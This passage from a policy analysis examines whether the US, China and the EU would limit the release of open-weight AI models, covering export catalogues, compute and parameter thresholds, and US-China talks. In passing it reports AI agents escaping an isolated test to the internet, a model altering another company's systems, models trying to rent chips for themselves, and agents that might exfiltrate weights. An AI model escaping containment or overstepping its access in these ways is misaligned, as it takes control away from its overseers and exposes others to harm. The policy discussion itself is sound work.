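A treaty might require hosts to run the kind of identity checks that stopped models in *RepliBench*. A rule meant to stop criminals from renting chips anonymously would also hinder an AI system trying to rent them for itself. MacCarthy thinks the real difficulty is facilities and companies beyond the reach of American law, and wants cooperation with China to deal with them. Judging by the arithmetic, two states would not be enough unless they also controlled the chips that everyone else needs.

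### Where the routes cross

For the first months of a dangerous system's existence, preventing loss of control seems to be mainly up to the few states where companies train and test it. How long that lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. They have trailed by roughly four to eight months in general ability, and if developers keep releasing weights, anyone could soon run a system like the one that only OpenAI had in July. Preventing loss of control would then require nearly as many states to join as preventing misuse.

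The months before open models catch up give defenders time to prepare, which is part of the case for putting training first. That time helps against hacking only if defenders can control a stronger closed model and use it to fix flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker open one.

A loss of control can also cause a leak. The July agents got from an isolated test to the internet through OpenAI's research network. If a similar group of agents reached the servers that store a model's weights, they could send the weights out or leave a way in for thieves. Secure testing therefore also protects a limit on releasing weights, and a state that allowed careless tests could undo other states' restraint without publishing anything.

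People can also deliberately turn misuse into loss of control. Someone might download a model, remove its refusals, give it money and a destructive aim, and leave it running unsupervised. This would become a loss of control once the person could no longer stop it. A cap on training or a limit on release could prevent both harms, but secure testing would prevent neither.

Meta's plans combine the two routes in one family of models. Muse Spark 1.1, the model that changed another company's systems during a test, is closed, but the public has been able to use it through Meta's service since 9 July. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August and plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights calls for stricter testing, because Meta can still withdraw version 1.1 but could not withdraw published weights.

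## Whether governments that promote open weights would limit their release

No American law requires Meta to get permission before it publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. A limit on release would have to come from the governments of the United States, China and probably France, which all encourage their companies to publish weights. Whether they would accept one depends on what they gain from open models and how much of that gain they would keep if only the most dangerous models were limited.

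### What governments gain from open weights

One gain from promoting open weights is influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis. It quotes a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt these models to accept Chinese technical standards along with them. The American government made a similar argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, writing that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

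Governments also want independence. An army or a finance ministry that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut it off. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models showed that being cut off is a practical worry. Some Chinese scholars point out that even a domestic closed model leaves its users dependent on its owner.

China's shortage of chips gives it a further reason to favor open weights. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute, which he thought put it two years behind. When a company publishes its weights, programmers elsewhere improve the model for free and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it. Companies also gain customers. A director at Z.ai said Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning a Chinese company's paid online service,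 so the company has to publish its weights to reach them.

Open models are often cheaper too. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 at $20. The gap is partly due to V4 Pro being the weaker model, but open weights also let any host undercut the developer.

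A limit on the few most dangerous models would preserve most of these gains. A hospital that wants a cheap model it can run itself doesn't need one that writes working exploits. But the limit would reduce prestige, which comes from being close to the frontier. DeepSeek became famous by matching o1, and a government that held back its companies' best models would give up some of that attention.

### The American record

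In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It exempted published weights because officials had concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, which was sensible because anyone could already download something stronger. But a foreign company could then have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

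The rule never operated because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it. Cheung and Wang call this the rule's rescission, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the formal repeal came only in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. The rule had exempted open models from the start, so its repeal is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a dangerous release.

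The policies that followed are better evidence. The Action Plan called for federal support for open models and left the decision to publish with developers, though it also called for the government to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks. In June 2026 the administration issued an order on testing advanced models, and in August it decided to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy argued that the review should cover them. His case is strong because the government now focuses mostly on models whose developers could still withdraw them.

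When the US government acts against open models, it mostly restricts its own use of them. Global Times reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, but the order did not cover private companies.

President Trump also sounds opposed to any agreement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "globalist" regulation and anything else that could control or restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, which cites Fox News. That would include a limit on release. But five months earlier his own Commerce Department had restrained two of the strongest American models with a letter, so the speech does not reliably show what his administration would do in an emergency.

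That letter also qualifies a claim by Cheung and Wang, who write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. This is about right for published weights, which American export rules generally do not restrict. For unpublished weights, the government has at least shown that it can require a licence before foreigners use a model. Nobody has tested whether it could use the same power to stop a company from publishing weights.

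### Xi's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that the world must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials routinely pair development with security in this way, and Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that they have not yet decided how to balance the two. He disagrees with the many listeners who took Xi's call for openness as a promise that Chinese companies would go on publishing model weights whatever the risk.

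Their actions that month favoured openness. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before the speech and published the weights ten days after it. Webster thinks the government could have stopped the release, so officials must have found the risk acceptable.

At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance development. The new organisation mainly offers access to models, which its members can already download.

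China's diplomatic relations would therefore suffer if its companies suddenly stopped publishing weights. It could limit the damage by supplying models to members privately. The Commerce Ministry has since promised more help with technology exports among members for training, sharing and joint rule-making. But if all 29 founding members held a restricted model, and each had a 1% chance a year of a leak, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 25%.

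### The draft export catalogue

China's most important measure came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The government has kept this catalogue since 2001. According to ChinaTalk (2026), recent additions had mostly covered rare earths, magnets and batteries, where other countries depend on Chinese production.

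The draft would require a company to get a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three criteria.

| Test | Chinese models that pass it |
|---|---|
| Training with at least 10^26 FLOP | None released by 20 October 2026; the largest took about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
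| A place in the global top ten on public rankings | Depends on the ranking, and could include many smaller models |

The compute test uses the same figure as the American rule of 2025, so both governments already have it in their own documents. That figure would be of little use as a shared limit on release today, because the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth as much compute.

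ChinaTalk considers the number of parameters a better measure of the Chinese frontier, because companies short of chips build very large models and use only a small part of them for each token. The weakness of this measure is that developers choose the number. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active at a time, would use about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb if trained on 30 trillion tokens. That is nearly twice the estimate for K3 on the same amount of text, yet the model would meet neither test. The threshold may also soon cover ordinary flagship models, since The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

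The top-ten test is the broadest and the vaguest. The rankings could concern overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or efficiency in training, and the draft names no organisation to do the ranking. A weak but popular model could qualify, as could one of the world's safest. The test uses a model's rank at the time of export, so it would stop covering a dangerous model once ten others had overtaken it, even though the model would be no less dangerous. The test better suits a government that wants to protect valuable technology than one that wants to contain a fixed level of harm.

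Two further entries in the draft cover models that a company trains and offers as a service. They would forbid exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require licences for exports of those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary from a Beijing law firm, warns that sending the weights abroad could count as an export even if the data never left China.

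### Automatic licences and the duty to register

The draft restricts open models much less than the three tests suggest. It does not cover technology that companies have already made public through open release or academic papers. K3 passes the parameter test, but its weights are public, so anyone may share them. ChinaTalk points out that this exclusion gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final.

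A company that wanted to publish a new model above a threshold would need a licence but would get it automatically. The Commerce Ministry's published answers, which the technology site IT之家 reproduces in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), say the company could release the model more or less as soon as it files. As written, the licence would give the government notice of a release without delaying it.

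Automatic licensing does not apply, however, to technology on the prohibited list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the list includes AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. This is closer to a ban on releasing a dangerous capability than anything in American law. It is unclear whether it would cover a general-purpose model that happened to be good at hacking. The public-domain exemption also covers prohibited AI technology, so although a company that published a forbidden model would have broken the rules, everyone who copied it afterwards might be exporting legally.

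None of the 23 AI entries in Akin's summary concerns a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Under biomedicine, the draft prohibits exporting certain techniques for modifying pathogens, but it would not stop a company from publishing a model that could explain them. This omission matters because biological harm is the strongest reason to limit release.

Installing a restricted model on foreign computers would require a licence, but offering access through an app, website or programming interface would not. A company using its own cloud abroad could get the licence automatically. A Chinese developer could therefore keep its weights private and sell access worldwide, and others could still use that access to distil the model.

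Although the revised catalogue is still a draft, companies have had to register since 16 October before exporting anything in it, including exports already under way. Registration covers sales of technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad and changes that put it under foreign control. Companies judge for themselves whether they need to register. ChinaTalk found no such duty in earlier revisions, and notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights.

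IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state broadcaster's social-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and gone on to publish their models and license them abroad. That took them six days at most. The report was clearly meant to reassure people, but it also showed that two leading developers had gone to a ministry before publishing weights.

The comment period closed on 15 November, and China does not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, describes the catalogue as a proposal, though the firm may have written it before the comment period ended.

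### How Chinese companies have responded

Some companies have become more careful without waiting for the final text. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

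The draft is probably only part of the explanation. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 earlier in the year. Webster attributes that to business, since Alibaba earns more when customers run its models on its cloud. It went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 also came two months before the draft. But companies may have seen the rules coming. Cheung and Wang cite a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and that officials had raised the idea of treating leaks and thefts of AI technology as national-security offences.

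It is also unclear how much protection the changes give. Outsiders would have to fine-tune Hy4 and K3.1 Pro to find out how easily the missing skills come back. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyber attacks from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

### What might make Beijing refuse a licence

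Webster expects Chinese officials to curb releases only when a security risk they cannot reduce outweighs the economic and reputational benefits. He doubts that fear of dissidents will be the reason, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely and a strong model needs expensive hardware. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model is a more plausible reason, since it would damage the country's reputation and perhaps its own networks. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike, an American security company, had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, but this evidently did not lead officials to curb releases. A demonstration that a model could help make a novel pathogen might, though Webster thinks officials could respond with filtering and other safeguards and let companies go on publishing.

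He adds that a country slightly behind the frontier can watch others run into problems first. If American laboratories encounter a new danger about six months before Chinese ones, Beijing would have that long to stop the next release. This reasoning holds for dangers that appear suddenly in the newest models, but not for those discovered in a model already published, because that release can no longer be stopped.

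Chinese scholars have proposed more definite rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposes that companies file notice of basic models, that frontier models go through export controls and a security assessment, and that models bearing on national security should in principle not be published. Huang Li proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Huang's test is close to the capability threshold that a shared limit would need. These are academic proposals, but Cheung and Wang report that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of sorting models into tiers to ordinary readers.

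An export control also differs from a limit on publication. Under an export control, China could stop foreigners from getting a model while letting thousands of its own companies hold the weights. Some copies would soon cross the border, so the other parties to an agreement would want China to restrict publication at home as well.

### The European Union

European law already treats the strongest open models more strictly than American or Chinese rules do. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open licence need not prepare the technical documents that other developers must, but it still has to summarise its training data and have a copyright policy.

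The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American and Chinese figure, poses such a risk. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though withdrawal and recall would do little once people had downloaded the weights.

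The European Act's threshold covers Mistral Large 2 and probably Kimi K3, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just below it. The Act also applies to a Chinese company that lets Europeans download its weights, but the Commission would have little leverage over a company with no sales in Europe.

If France is the third state that could break a limit on release, a commitment by the EU might secure much of what an agreement needs from France, because Mistral, the leading French developer, is already subject to EU rules. The French government would still have to agree. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves, and Mistral has become more important to French policy since then.

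| Rule | Threshold for the strictest duties | Treatment of open weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American control of January 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Never enforced, now repealed |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, presumed to carry systemic risk | Lighter duties below the threshold, full duties above it | In force |
| Chinese draft catalogue | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | Automatic licence | Draft, with registration in force |

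### States that build on other countries' weights

Most governments that promote open models don't have a frontier developer. Japan supported Rakuten's model, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent one on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Cheung and Wang. These governments could not break a limit on release by publishing frontier weights of their own. But they would lose access to future open models, and they could lobby against a limit or help a company willing to release such models.

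Their position has already become less comfortable. Singapore can keep every public version of Qwen, but if Alibaba continues to hold back its flagship, a Singaporean agency that wanted its own copy would need Alibaba's consent and, under the draft, a Chinese licence. Singapore is also one of the five countries that now need US licences to import advanced chips. A government in that position has good reason to want both powers bound by published rules, even strict ones, because either could now change decisions it depends on without consulting it.

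The two powers could therefore promise other countries supervised access to restricted models and continued release of everything below the threshold. The promise would be worth more if both made it, because a country that distrusted one supplier could turn to the other.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to discuss some of this. In September 2026 they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that he expected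 the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The meeting came days after the new American chip rule, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The AI dialogue began as a way to avoid misunderstandings, but it could easily become leverage in the dispute over chips.

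Open weights are not on the published agenda, but talks on testing could still cover them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. Such a duty would naturally apply to open models, for which the moment of release matters most. But the United States has left open models out of its testing order, so its officials would have little experience to share on the models that worry other countries most.

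### Would either government use these powers?

Past policy consistently supports the view that a government that promotes open weights will not limit their release. The Biden administration exempted open weights from its export control, the Trump administration exempted them from testing, and the Chinese ministries offered them automatic licences. Officials made each of these decisions knowing that nobody can recall a published model. The American and Chinese governments also each worry that if they hold back their own companies, the other country's companies will take their customers.

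However, these decisions all concerned models that the governments found tolerable, so they don't show what either government would do about a model it considered intolerable. China's case for openness could also weaken if its companies obtained more chips or earned enough by selling access. They would then have less reason to give away their best weights, as Alibaba's behaviour already suggests.

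One could argue the opposite, that both powers now have tools that could support a limit. The case is stronger for China. Its government has made companies register before they publish, drafted a licence that it could stop granting automatically, and proposed banning exports of one dangerous capability. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but is not doing so. Officials may want that power mainly as leverage in trade disputes. A licensing office set up for that purpose could still refuse a dangerous model, but other countries would find it hard to tell whether it had refused for safety or commercial reasons.

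The United States has fewer means of limiting the release of open weights. It can order a company to stop serving a closed model to foreigners, and its evaluators at CAISI test open models after release. But it does not require American companies to complete any procedure before publishing weights.

Much of the benefit of openness comes from being more open than a rival, which favours a joint limit over separate ones. If China alone held back its strongest models, Meta could win over the programmers and foreign governments that now use Chinese ones. If both countries held back models above the same threshold, neither would lose users to the other, though a French or Emirati company might gain some. But a country that runs its own copy of a model for independence benefits whatever its rivals publish, so a joint limit would harm it as much as separate ones.

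The first steps would be small. China could make the automatic licence depend on passing a test for cyber and biological risks, and its ministries could still add this condition to the final catalogue. The United States could put open models back into its testing order. Making publication depend on the test results would probably require a new law from Congress, which would have to survive the argument that weights are speech.
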